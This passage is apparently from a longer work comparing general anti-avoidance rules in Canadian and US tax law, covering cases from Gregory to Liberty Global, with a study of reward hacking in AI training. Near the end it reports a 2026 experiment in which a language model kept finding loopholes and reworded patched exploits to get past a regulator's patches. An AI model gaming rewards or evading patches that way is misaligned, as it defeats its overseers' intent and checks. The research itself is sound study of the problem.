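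Matco found a fund manager, Deans Knight Capital Management, that wanted to buy corporate debt cheaply after the 2008 financial crisis. The manager used Forbes instead of forming a new company, renamed it Deans Knight Income Corporation and raised over $100 million from the public in March 2009. The investments did well, and between 2009 and 2012 the company deducted nearly $65 million of the old losses and credits. It had warned investors that the tax authority might challenge this. After losing the case in 2023, the company announced that it would forfeit the roughly $21.6 million it had deposited in 2014 to cover the disputed tax (Deans Knight Income Corporation, 2023).

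### The majority and the dissent

By then, both sides accepted that nobody had acquired control within the meaning of section 111(5), so only the question of abuse remained. The Tax Court found none, the Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court ruled for the government seven to one.

Justice Rowe, for the majority, distinguished between Parliament's reason for making a rule and the means it chose. He treated the test of voting control as the means. In his view, Parliament's reason was to stop unrelated people from acquiring a company in order to set its losses against profits from a different business, for the benefit of new shareholders.

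As evidence, he cited the wider structure of the act, in which taxpayers generally deduct only their own losses, and the exception for a buyer who keeps the old business going. He also quoted Walter Gordon, the finance minister in 1963, who had described to Parliament how a man with a profitable business would buy a defunct company, transfer his business to it and use up its losses. Gordon said the practice should be stopped.

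Rowe called voting control a "rough proxy" for what concerned Parliament, much as a training reward is a proxy for what the designers want. Parliament had good reasons for choosing voting control, because it was a clear test and a test of practical influence would have applied too broadly. For example, a lender who imposed strict terms on a struggling company might have counted as controlling it. But choosing a sensible test did not show that Parliament was content with every deal that passed it.

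Rowe therefore criticised the lower courts for describing the purpose as preventing "effective" or "actual" control. Those phrases sounded like new legal tests, and they didn't explain why control mattered. He compared the deal's result with the aim he had identified. Forbes had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only its tax losses connected it to the old company. Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control by contract. Newco could in theory refuse the business that Matco proposed, but it would lose the $800,000 guarantee, and Forbes could not do anything else.

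Justice Côté dissented. She agreed that a taxpayer can abuse a precise rule, but thought this one's precision was part of its purpose. Since 1988 the act had distinguished between voting control and control in practice, and Parliament had used control in practice as the test elsewhere while keeping voting control in section 111(5). A clear test also helps struggling companies, because investors know in advance whether a rescue will stop the company from deducting its past losses. She thought that when Parliament leaves a highly foreseeable gap open, it probably does so deliberately.

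Côté also objected that "functional equivalence" had no known limits. Shareholders who break an ordinary contract may have to pay damages, but they can still vote as they like, so in her view a contract could never be equivalent to legal control. The Tax Court had also believed the finance chief's evidence that Newco had a real choice about selling its shares. Côté would have allowed the appeal even if she had accepted Rowe's statement of the law's purpose.

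Lawyers disagreed about how broadly the ruling applies. *The GAAR applied* (2023), a commentary from York University's law school, concluded that the GAAR will probably apply whenever a taxpayer achieves the functional equivalent of what a provision aims to prevent. In *Deans Knight*, Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts, who had represented the Canadian Chamber of Commerce in the case, read the judgment more narrowly and argued that it had kept voting control as the threshold. Rowe did say that other deals falling short of voting control would not necessarily be abusive, but his comparison also covered the company's business and owners.

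The result would probably have been less certain under Britain's rule, since the British panel cleared M's loan in 2022 even though the arrangement went against the policy of the legislation. A Canadian court would have found abuse if it saw a clear conflict with the purpose of a provision.

### *Alta Energy*: a gap left open on purpose

Two years earlier, in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg S.A.R.L.* (2021), Côté had written for the majority and Rowe had been one of the dissenters. The case concerned an American-owned company with oil and gas rights in Alberta. In 2012 its owners restructured the group so that a new Luxembourg company held its shares. The next year the Luxembourg company sold them to Chevron for about $680 million, making a gain of more than $380 million. It passed the proceeds straight to a Canadian partnership above it in the group and never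 did any other business.

Canada would normally tax a foreigner's gain on shares that get most of their value from Canadian land or resources. But its treaty with Luxembourg exempted Luxembourg residents if the company whose shares were sold used the property in its business. The government accepted that the seller, a Luxembourg company, was a resident and met the conditions, but argued that the treaty was meant to benefit only residents with substantial economic connections to Luxembourg.

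The Supreme Court found no such purpose, by six to three. The majority thought Canada had given up some tax in return for investment when it departed from the standard model treaty to include this exemption. Both countries knew that foreigners used companies in places like Luxembourg to claim treaty benefits. They had excluded certain Luxembourg holding companies from the treaty but had not required other companies to have economic ties to Luxembourg. The majority concluded that the Luxembourg company had made the kind of investment Canada wanted to attract, and that the government was trying to renegotiate its bargain in court.

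The dissenters thought the treaty was meant to give the right to tax to the country with the closest economic connection to the income, and that a company with no real activity in Luxembourg defeated that purpose. They saw no reason to infer that Canada had approved of such companies just because it had failed to exclude them. Canada already had a GAAR when it signed the treaty and could reasonably have relied on it.

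In *Deans Knight*, Rowe explained why the taxpayer had won the earlier case. Canada had accepted the loss of revenue in its treaty with Luxembourg. But Parliament had never chosen to allow trade in tax losses and had repeatedly tightened the law against it, so the history of patches counted against the taxpayer in *Deans Knight*. In the platinum sponge case, NMB had tried to draw the opposite conclusion from Britain's patches.

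The government won four of the six GAAR cases that the Supreme Court decided between 2005 and 2023. It won *Mathew*, *Lipson* (2009), *Copthorne* (2011) and *Deans Knight*, and lost *Canada Trustco* and *Alta Energy*. In *Lipson*, a family had used an anti-avoidance rule to avoid tax. These six cases don't show how often the government wins GAAR cases overall, because they leave out settlements and lower-court decisions, and the Supreme Court chooses most of the tax appeals it hears.

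### The 2024 reforms

The federal government had begun consulting on a stronger GAAR in 2022, before the *Deans Knight* ruling. Suarez and his co-authors argued that the ruling was a reason to reconsider the proposed amendments, but Parliament passed them in June 2024. Most of the amendments apply to transactions from 1 January 2024.

The second of the three tests is now easier for the government to meet, because a transaction can be an avoidance transaction if obtaining the tax benefit was *one of* its main purposes. Suppose an owner reorganises her company mainly to prepare for her children to take over, but also to save a lot of tax. Under the old law, the court would have stopped at the second test because her primary purpose was not tax. Now it may have to consider whether she abused the act.

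Parliament also told judges to treat a significant lack of economic substance as an important consideration tending to show abuse. The signs include money that moves in a circle, an expected tax saving larger than the expected non-tax return, and a taxpayer whose chances of profit and loss hardly change. The United States has a separate statutory test of economic substance, but in Canada a lack of it does not settle the case. A deal like Canada Trustco's would look considerably weaker under this provision. The provision might add less to a case like *Deans Knight*, where outside investors put real money into a new business.

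For transactions after the amendments became law on 20 June 2024, a taxpayer who loses under the GAAR can owe a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit. At that rate, the buyer of the £5,000 scheme in the earlier British example should refuse it if the chance of failure is above 70%. Under Britain's heavier penalty, the threshold is about 55%.

The tax authority also has three more years to reassess a taxpayer under the GAAR. Taxpayers can avoid both the penalty and the extra years by disclosing the transaction. Their incentive to disclose therefore grows with the tax at stake, unlike under DOTAS, which relied at first on small fixed fines.

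Finally, a new preamble makes clear that the GAAR can apply whether or not anyone foresaw the strategy. This weakens the foreseeability argument Côté used in both cases, although a court could still find that Parliament had foreseen a gap and wanted it. For treaties, an international convention has added a rule that denies a benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless the benefit fits the treaty's object and purpose. Bowden, a lawyer at Afridi & Angell, thinks this wording may be hard to reconcile with *Alta Energy*.

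Judges may not interpret the amendments for some time, since the Supreme Court ruled on Forbes and Matco's agreement fifteen years after they signed it. TaxPage (2026), a Canadian tax law site, reports that auditors and judges still use the three questions from *Canada Trustco*. In *3295940 Canada Inc.* (2024), decided under the old law, the Federal Court of Appeal ruled for the taxpayer partly because a realistic and legitimate alternative would have produced a similar tax result.

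### Do judges invent the purpose?

A tax practitioner quoted by Investment Executive after the 2005 decisions predicted that the new approach would give judges more freedom to rule against tax-planning deals they disliked. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that the GAAR is not for punishing conduct that judges consider immoral, but a judge could sincerely follow that instruction and still interpret the law's purpose in a way that suits one side.

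This test is difficult to apply because a law's purpose can be described broadly or narrowly. Suppose a law cuts taxes for firms with fewer than ten employees, and a firm with twelve splits into two companies of six to qualify. The split looks abusive if the law's purpose is to help small businesses, because the business is as large as before. But if the purpose is to help firms below a limit that anyone can check, the two companies qualify. Both descriptions fit the law's wording, and the judge's choice between them nearly decides the case.

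In *Deans Knight*, the Tax Court, the Federal Court of Appeal, the Supreme Court majority and Côté gave four different statements of the purpose of one section. Yet Côté accepted much of Rowe's analysis of the section's wording and history, and nobody doubted that Parliament wanted to restrict trade in tax losses. The judges disagreed about whether Parliament had also wanted buyers to be able to rely on the exact limit it set. Rowe had evidence for his answer, since the minister had described a very similar practice in a 1963 speech and said he wanted to stop it. But the speech did not show how much certainty Parliament would have given up to stop it completely.

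The objection has more force against both sides in *Alta Energy*. The two countries that write a treaty may want different things from it, and *Tax Notes*, a tax journal, asked whether a treaty's purpose is even the same as what its negotiators intended. The majority relied heavily on what the countries had left out of the treaty, while the dissenters relied on a general theory of how treaties divide taxing rights. The dissenters called the abuse clear, but the six judges in the majority found no abuse.

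If the government must show that abuse is clear, a division like that is a reason to let the taxpayer win. Under Britain's double reasonableness test, reasonable disagreement counts in the taxpayer's favour, but Canadian law does not require judges to treat it that way. Each Canadian judge decides whether the abuse seems clear, and the majority prevails. Under the 2024 reforms, judges reach this third question in more cases, but the reforms give no guidance on how broadly to describe a law's purpose.

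## The United States: listed tax shelters and the economic substance test

In Canada a transaction's lack of economic substance is only evidence of abuse, but in the United States it can be enough to cancel the tax benefit. American judges developed this economic substance test over 75 years, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Since 2000 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has also published a growing list of schemes that taxpayers must report using. The country therefore targets individual schemes and applies a general test at the same time.

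### Evelyn Gregory's six-day company

Evelyn Gregory owned a company, United Mortgage, that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. In 1928 she wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had handed them to her directly, she would have owed income tax on their full value as a dividend. But the law did not tax shareholders on what they received in a corporate reorganisation, which it defined to include a company moving some of its assets into a new company with the same owner.

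LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering*, a summary for law students, gives the dates. On 18 September Gregory created the Averill Corporation. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her. On 24 September Averill dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares, which she immediately sold for about $133,000. She reported a capital gain of about $76,000, and the tax rate on capital gains was lower than the top rate on dividends.

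The tax commissioner ignored Averill and taxed Gregory as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend, according to the 1934 appeal decision, *Helvering v. Gregory*. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice Sutherland accepted that taxpayers may legally reduce their tax and that Gregory had followed the terms of the statute. But he held that, apart from the tax motive, she also had to have done what the statute intended. The statute was meant for companies reorganising a business, and Averill had never had one.

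Later judges turned this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine. In the US Tax Court decision *Patel v. Commissioner*, Judge Jones (2025) explains that appeal courts usually considered whether a transaction had real effects beyond tax and whether the taxpayer had a business purpose. Some courts required both, some accepted either, and others weighed a range of factors, so the same scheme could succeed in one part of the country and fail in another.

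### A shelter with numbers

In the 1990s, banks, accountancy firms and law firms designed tax shelters as products to sell repeatedly. Their early customers included large companies. Merrill Lynch, for example, sold Colgate-Palmolive a partnership with a foreign bank that owed no American tax. The partnership reported a large gain while the bank owned most of the partnership. It reported a large loss after Colgate had taken over nearly all of it. Colgate wanted to set the loss against a gain of about $105 million from selling a subsidiary. In *ACM Partnership*, the courts disallowed the loss because the partnership's gain and loss existed only for tax purposes.

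By the end of the decade promoters were also selling to individuals who had made fortunes from their businesses. One popular family of shelters was called Son of BOSS, after an earlier scheme. It included BLIPS (Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure), which the accountancy firm KPMG sold in 1999 and 2000.

In simplified figures, suppose an entrepreneur sells her company at a gain of $20 million and owes 20% tax on it, or $4 million. BLIPS would work like this:

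1. A bank lends her $50 million. The contract calls $30 million of this the principal and the other $20 million a premium, which the bank pays because she has agreed to an interest rate far above the market rate.
2. She puts the $50 million into a partnership, along with $200,000 of her own. The partnership takes over the loan, so her stake is really worth $200,000.
3. For tax purposes, the cost of her stake is what she put in minus the debt the partnership took over. The promoter counts only the $30 million of principal as debt, on the theory that the obligation attached to the premium is too uncertain to count. On paper, her stake has cost her $20.2 million.
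4. The partnership makes a few small currency trades. After about two months it repays the bank, and she leaves with shares worth $200,000. Under the tax rules these shares take on the $20.2 million cost of her stake, so when she sells them she reports a loss of $20 million.

The loss cancels her gain and saves her the $4 million. If the promoter, the bank and the lawyers together charge 6% of the loss, she pays $1.2 million and ends up $2.8 million better off. The bank gets all its money back, and she never risks more than the fees and her own $200,000.

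In 2005 KPMG admitted fraud over BLIPS and similar shelters and agreed to pay $456 million. Some customers were still in court two decades later. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026) describes a BLIPS transaction with a reported loss of $78.5 million. On 2 November 2026 an appeal court rejected the taxpayers' challenge to about $22.2 million in tax and penalties. By then the argument was about whether the IRS had missed a deadline.

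The general test worked against BLIPS, but it didn't always lead to penalties for the people who used the shelter. In *Klamath* (2009), an appeal court held that the transactions lacked economic substance, yet the investors escaped penalties because they had relied in good faith on professional advice. Promoters usually included a lawyer's opinion in what they sold, which gave customers some protection against penalties.

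### What listing a scheme does

The IRS listed Son of BOSS in August 2000. A listing describes a type of transaction that the IRS considers tax avoidance. Anyone who has used it must report it on a special form with their tax return, and advisers must also report it and keep lists of their clients. A listing mainly helps the IRS find the users of a scheme it already knows about, whereas Britain intended its disclosure rules to uncover schemes that officials had not yet seen.

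The duty also covers any transaction that is "substantially similar" to a listed one. A transaction qualifies if it is meant to produce a similar tax result and either has similar facts or relies on a similar strategy. Under the regulations, taxpayers must read the phrase broadly in favour of disclosure. The entrepreneur would still have to report the scheme if her promoter replaced the bank loan with a pair of options that created the same false cost.

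But listing a scheme does not cancel the tax benefit. The IRS still has to audit the taxpayer and show that the scheme fails under an ordinary provision or the general test. The penalty for not reporting a listed transaction is now 75% of the tax saved, up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company. The entrepreneur, who saved $4 million, would therefore pay only $100,000. A more serious consequence is that the IRS's time limit for claiming the tax does not run out while the scheme remains unreported.

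Some promoters ignored their reporting duties. In a 1998 memo that Senate investigators later published, a KPMG partner argued against registering a shelter called OPIS under an older reporting law. He put the average fee at $360,000 per deal and the maximum penalty for not registering at $31,000.

Other shelters used the same idea in a different legal form. One used a straddle, a pair of opposite bets like the two linked assets in the *Ramsay* example, and gave the gain to someone who owed no tax on it and the loss to the customer. In 2002, the IRS listed a version that used partnerships and, later that year, another that could use a type of small company. In 2003, it listed a third that used bank-run trust funds. Officials thought each version needed its own notice, even with the "substantially similar" clause.

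Promoters and their clients have also challenged the list itself in court. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed CIC Services, a firm that managed small insurance companies for their owners, to sue over an IRS notice that made its clients' arrangements reportable. In 2022 a lower court struck down that notice, and an appeals court in *Mann Construction* threw out the listing of another scheme because the IRS had published it without first inviting public comments. The IRS has since used formal regulations to list schemes, which takes longer, but the list is still growing. *Penalties under codified economic substance doctrine upheld*, in the American accountancy journal The Tax Adviser, also reports that the IRS has listed certain arrangements involving charitable trusts that pay their donors an annuity.

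### The 2010 law

In 2010, Congress settled the disagreement between the appeal courts. Under section 7701(o) of the tax code, a transaction to which the doctrine is relevant has economic substance only if it passes both halves of the test. It must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from that effect. The entrepreneur fails the first half because, without the tax saving, the scheme only costs her $1.2 million in fees. She would also struggle to name a non-tax reason for borrowing $50 million for two months at a very high interest rate.

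A taxpayer who fails the test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20% of that tax, or 40% if the return did not adequately disclose the transaction. Congress also removed the defence that had saved the investors in *Klamath*. Practitioners quoted in *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) call this strict liability, because the penalty applies regardless of what the taxpayer intended or what her lawyer told her.

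As in the British and Canadian examples, a penalty lowers the highest chance of failure the entrepreneur should accept. Here it falls from 70% to about 58% at the lower penalty rate and 50% at the higher one.

She gets a lower penalty rate if she discloses the scheme, but disclosure also makes an audit more likely. Suppose the scheme is certain to fail if the IRS examines it. If she discloses it and the IRS audits her, she pays $4.8 million in tax and penalty. If she hides it and the IRS has a one-in-five chance of finding it, she pays $5.6 million if caught, or $1.12 million on average. A higher penalty for hiding a scheme therefore works only if the IRS finds a good share of hidden schemes.

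### Adding a little real profit

An obvious way for tax planners to respond to a general test based on economic effects is to add such effects to their transactions. In September 1992 the computer maker Compaq bought shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum just before they paid a dividend and sold them back about an hour later. It received a dividend of $22.5 million and lost about $20.7 million on the resale, for a profit of roughly $1.9 million before tax. But the Netherlands withheld $3.4 million in tax from the dividend, which left Compaq about $1.5 million down until it claimed an American credit for the Dutch tax. It also used the loss on the shares to reduce tax on an unrelated gain.

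The Tax Court counted the Dutch tax as a cost and found that Compaq's trades had no real prospect of profit. In 2001 an appeal court reversed this decision. It measured the profit before all taxes, including the Dutch one, and found that the trades made money. It held that they had economic substance, although they had been arranged to remove nearly all risk.

Other courts were less generous to taxpayers. The Tax Court had held in *Sheldon* (1990) that a potential gain could be too small to matter compared with the deductions claimed. *Sala* (2010) concerned a currency investment with a real chance of profit, but the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals held that some potential profit could not give substance to a transaction that was otherwise a sham.

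The 2010 law largely adopts this stricter view. A court may count the potential for profit only if the expected pre-tax profit, after fees, is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. Suppose the entrepreneur's promoter adds a currency bet with a 1% chance of winning $10 million. Even if the bet costs nothing to place, its expected value is only $100,000, so after fees of $1.2 million she still expects to lose money. If fees were low enough to leave an expected profit of $100,000, that profit would be only 2.5% of the $4 million tax saving.

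The statute sets no threshold for substantial profit, so a planner could try to pass the test by adding a bigger investment. If the entrepreneur's partnership also held $40 million of ordinary bonds for a year and earned 5%, it would make $2 million. Courts can respond by considering the bonds separately from the scheme. In *Coltec* (2006) an appeal court examined only the step that produced the tax benefit and disregarded the business purpose of the wider arrangement. The entrepreneur didn't need BLIPS to buy bonds, so the income from them shouldn't count as profit from the shelter.

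### An eye surgeon's insurance companies

Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant", and courts must decide whether it is relevant as if Congress had never passed the section. Without some limit, a company's decision to fund a subsidiary with a loan instead of shares, purely because interest is deductible, could fail both halves of the test. The decision barely changes the group's economic position and may have no purpose besides saving tax. Yet Congress's tax staff described such choices as basic business transactions that the law was not meant to disturb.

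The Tax Court first considered the limit in *Patel*. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and the insurers could elect to pay no tax on premium income up to an annual cap, $1.2 million for most of the period. Between 2013 and 2016 his businesses paid the two insurers just over $4.5 million, while keeping their commercial insurance, which covered many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year.

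In 2012 Patel's assistant emailed to ask "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". Jones found that Patel supplied target premiums and that the actuary changed his prices on request. About half the premiums went into a reinsurance pool, and much of that money came back within a year. The business plan gave commercial reasons for the first insurer, but an adviser had written it after Patel decided to go ahead.

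All the judges who took part agreed with Jones that relevance is a separate question, which a court must answer before it applies the two-part test. She answered it by checking whether courts had used the doctrine in similar cases before 2010. They had used it in insurance cases, including cases about insurers owned by their customers, so it was relevant to Patel. He then lost on economic substance and owed penalties, including some at the 40% rate for some years. But the IRS could not charge the economic substance penalty for 2013 because its agent had not obtained a supervisor's approval in the required way. Tax Controversy 360, a law firm's blog, notes that a taxpayer can get the lower rate only by disclosing the transaction when filing the return.

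The Tax Court has since followed *Patel*. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court imposed a 40% penalty on Curtis Kadau, the owner of a metal coating business with a similar insurer.

### Liberty Global's four days in December

The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) concerned a much larger sum and a gap in the 2017 tax act. The act taxes American owners each year on most of a foreign subsidiary's earnings. It exempts the rest and lets corporate owners deduct dividends paid from it. A sale of the subsidiary can also count as a dividend, up to the amount of its untaxed earnings. But the annual tax applies only to someone who owns the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year. An owner who sold before then could avoid the annual tax and still claim the deduction.

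Liberty Global's American company held a majority stake in Telenet, a Belgian telecoms business, and planned to sell the stake to the group's British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. Over four days in December 2018, the group rearranged its Belgian companies. It reduced one company's share capital, transferred a lending subsidiary for $4 and changed a company's legal form. For American tax purposes, these steps gave Telenet $4.8 billion of earnings, although they took place within the group and did not meaningfully change its economic position. The American company then sold its stake, treated the gain as a dividend and eventually claimed a deduction for all of it. Its advisers had worked through sixteen versions of the plan, which they called Project Soy.

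The Treasury first closed the gap with a temporary regulation, issued in 2019 and backdated to the start of 2018. Liberty Global had known this might happen. It filed a return that followed the regulation, filed another two months later that ignored it, and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had not invited public comments first. The government then relied on the general test.

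Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps failed both halves of the test. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because it had followed the code's mechanical rules and used ordinary steps, such as choosing a company's legal form. In April 2026 the appeals court rejected this argument by two to one. Judge Murphy held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend. He considered the steps together because advisers could otherwise "inoculate" any scheme by including a few basic business transactions. Once the court disregarded the first three steps, the $2.4 billion gain was taxable.

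Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine is relevant only when the provision that grants the benefit depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. It would be relevant to a deduction for a "loss", for example, because that requires a real loss, but not to a company's choice of tax classification, which requires only filling in a form. She thought the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it disliked. Business groups agreed. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* summarises their objections, including that strict penalties are unfair under a test whose reach nobody can predict.

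Eid's approach offers more certainty, but it would also help tax planners, who could build schemes from provisions that mention nothing economic. Jones's approach works well for insurance, which courts had examined many times before 2010, but it gives less guidance on a gap that Congress created in 2017. Murphy's approach covers new gaps but requires judges to decide what Congress intended, the same difficulty that divided the Canadian judges in *Alta Energy*. Murphy had an easy case in this respect because Liberty Global did not claim that Congress had wanted it to have the deduction. The question could be much harder if a taxpayer did claim this.

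On 17 August 2026 the full appeal court voted nine to three against rehearing the case, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026). In November Liberty Global disclosed that it would ask the Supreme Court to take the case. According to McDermott Will & Schulte, the government is also suing the company for about $284 million in unpaid tax and penalties for the same year. Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* explains that the Tax Court generally follows the appeal court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal, so until the Supreme Court rules, it could apply different tests depending on where taxpayers live.

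### How taxpayers and the IRS have adapted

Chuck Hodges, a tax litigator at Jones Day, tells companies that their defence "starts at the deal table". In *Corporate IRS Strategies And The Economic Substance Doctrine*, he recommends recording the business reasons for a transaction, the alternatives and any change in risk before an audit begins. He says his firm won a related-party case because it could show real economic risk and had records from the time. This advice may lead some companies to drop deals that have no business reason, and others simply to write better memos. Judges can sometimes tell the difference, as they did with Patel's business plan, but his emails made it unusually easy.

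It is hard to say how much avoidance the 2010 law has prevented, because schemes that nobody buys never reach court. The IRS also used the law cautiously for years, and until 2022 its examiners needed a senior executive's approval to raise the doctrine. Hodges says the IRS now raises it more and more. Tyler Martinez of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which supported Liberty Global in court, expects the IRS to become even more aggressive, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026). Both men work on the taxpayers' side, and neither offers figures.

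## Reward patches: closing exploits one at a time while a model trains

A model in training can try another exploit in the next round, while a tax promoter may need months to design a new shelter after the IRS lists an old one. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated a regulator that closes each loophole as soon as a model exploits it, and kept training the model while the list of patches grew.

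### A regulator that patches after every round

The study has 72 environments, each with a set of written rules, a role for the model and a system for scoring its plans. For 32 of them, Liu and colleagues took real rules with known loopholes, in areas such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents. They removed the amendments that later closed those loopholes and kept the amendments as an answer key. Another 20 environments contain loopholes that the researchers planted with the help of a language model. The last 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that the model gets less help from what it has read about real institutions.

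One of the 32 is about airline tickets. The model plans a trip for a traveller and earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 points if the traveller arrives. The airline can suspend the traveller's frequent flyer account for breaking the terms of the ticket. One known loophole is hidden-city ticketing. If a ticket from Boston to Denver via Chicago costs less than a ticket from Boston to Chicago, someone going to Chicago can buy the Denver ticket and skip the second flight.

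Each round of training works like this:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring system and all the patches so far, and writes six plans.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list. It then works out the results and the score, using rules that the first model cannot see.
3. A plan that breaks a patch, or is malformed, earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if its score beats the best so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
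4. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and plans with below-average rewards less likely.
5. Gemini turns each successful exploit into a written patch, which the first model sees in the next round.

Suppose the best score so far is 300. A plan that saves $270 with a new trick scores 320 and, if it ranks first, earns the full reward of 2. A plan that saves $40 on an ordinary ticket scores 90 and earns little more than 0.5. A plan that uses a trick the regulator has already banned earns nothing. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes, but a new trick will usually earn more than an ordinary ticket.

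### How many historical loopholes the model found

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, for ten rounds in each environment, which gave it 60 plans. Its strategies matched 61.25% of the historical amendments (its recall). About nine in ten of its strategies exploited a loophole that one of the amendments had closed (a precision of 90.85%). Four other models trained in the same way matched between 46% and 52% of the amendments.

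Gemini also decided which strategies matched which amendments. Human annotators checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 93, so the matching looks fairly reliable. But a broad plan can match many amendments at once. One airline plan, which combined hidden-city tickets with several other tricks, matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment.

In the environment based on the Hatch–Waxman Act, an American law on generic drugs, the model found loopholes in roughly the order the authorities had dealt with them. It first found a way for brand-name companies to repeatedly delay a generic competitor by 30 months, which Congress stopped in 2003. It then found payments to generic makers for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later strategies resembled practices that Congress has considered banning but hasn't. The model had very probably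 read about these reforms before the experiment, which makes the similar order less impressive.

Liu and colleagues also tried three methods that used the same number of plans but did not train the model. The table shows what share of the amendments, or of the matching fixes for planted loopholes, each method recovered.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented worlds |
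|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with a patch after each exploit | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| All 60 plans at once, with no patches | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Without any patches, the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes in the real rules. It found fewer when the researchers showed it the growing list of patches, presumably because it kept writing plans similar to its earlier ones. Training more than offset this drop. The patches therefore restricted a model that could not learn from its rewards, but a model in training found ways around them.

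Training had no such advantage on the planted loopholes. Each of these environments was built around only one or two kinds of loophole, and the search stopped finding new ones sooner. Recall rose from 44% with the first strategy to 61% with all of them on the real rules, but only from 41% to 52% in the invented worlds. A developer who tests a patching process on planted exploits may therefore conclude too early that the patching is finished.

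The model's skill at finding loopholes also carried over to new rules, so patching one environment doesn't remove it. After training only on the real regulations, the best version of the model recovered over 15 percentage points more of the fixes for planted loopholes than a model trained directly on the environments containing them.

### A hundred rounds of patches

The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of the real environments. By the end, the model had found 65 loopholes in the airline rules, 64 in the drug patent rules, 46 in federal procurement, 32 in credit cards and 12 in the NBA salary cap. The regulator had added 54 patches to the airline rules alone.

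The later loopholes were worth less than the earlier ones. The model set its best airline score in the first round and its best credit card score in the second, and none of the five environments produced a new best score after about the halfway point. In the last round, no plans passed in four of the environments and one in six passed in the airline environment, which suggests that the accumulated patches were blocking nearly everything the model tried. A regulator who cared about the money lost rather than the number of loopholes might count this as a partial success.

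Liu and colleagues put more weight on the content of the later plans. In the drug patent and credit card environments, the model kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and adapted its description to the wording of the patches. In an invented example, if a patch forbade travellers to "book a ticket beyond their destination", the model could recommend "a flexible itinerary with an optional final flight". The "Groucho Plan" for British bonuses relied on similar relabelling.

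This finding also makes the count of loopholes harder to interpret. If many of the later plans are old exploits reworded, the airline rules may have had far fewer than 65 separate defects. The count would then depend more on how narrowly Gemini wrote its patches than on how many loopholes the rules contained.

### Penalties twenty times as high

The scoring systems deduct points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended social media account. Liu and colleagues also tried to deter the model by multiplying these deductions by up to 20 while leaving the gains unchanged. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on the share of historical loopholes the model recovered. Even at the highest setting, it recovered most of them.

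This seems to conflict with the tax examples, in which a 60% penalty greatly reduced the risk a taxpayer should accept. The way the study calculates rewards may partly explain the difference. A plan that obeys the patches earns at least 0.5 however many points it loses, and the rest of its reward depends on how it compares with other plans. If all six plans lead to a suspended account, making the penalty 20 times as large doesn't change their ranking. A taxpayer, by contrast, pays the whole penalty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that large penalties fail to deter people, or that they would fail in a training process where the reward reflected their full size.

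Changes to the training method did little better. The most effective one reduced the share of amendments the model recovered from 70% to 57%, on average, across three environments. But it made the model's plans less varied, which would also hinder the search for good honest answers.

### Why the search continued

The study's reward favoured plans that beat the best score so far, and a patched exploit earned nothing, so the model had a reason to keep looking for something new. The study therefore doesn't show on its own that patching never ends.

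Ordinary training on coding tasks usually has no bonus for novelty, and a program that works passes the tests and earns the full reward. Once a developer has blocked the easy exploits, solving the task may be the easiest way left to earn that reward. In the airline environment, however, an honest traveller can never do as well as one with a working trick. Tax is closer to the airline case, because a taxpayer who gives up a scheme has to pay the tax.

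Gemini, acting as the regulator, also moved faster than regulators usually do, patching each exploit without consulting anyone or waiting to see what several exploits had in common. A regulator that waited might have written a broader definition, as British officials eventually did for bonuses. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not a measurement of real damage.

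The regulator in the study never added a general rule that a plan would earn nothing if it defeated the purpose of the regulations, so the results can't show whether such a rule would have worked better than the patches. Someone would also have had to decide which plans broke the rule. The trained model would have been a poor judge, since it recognised only a minority of its own loopholes as exploits. Liu and colleagues recommend independent review and patches that target the mechanism of an exploit, but they did not test either.

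### Leaked answers in coding tasks

Developers of coding models have to patch real training environments. They often build a task by taking a public project, restoring the code to its state before a bug was fixed, and asking the model to fix that bug. The reward depends on how the model's fix performs on hidden tests.

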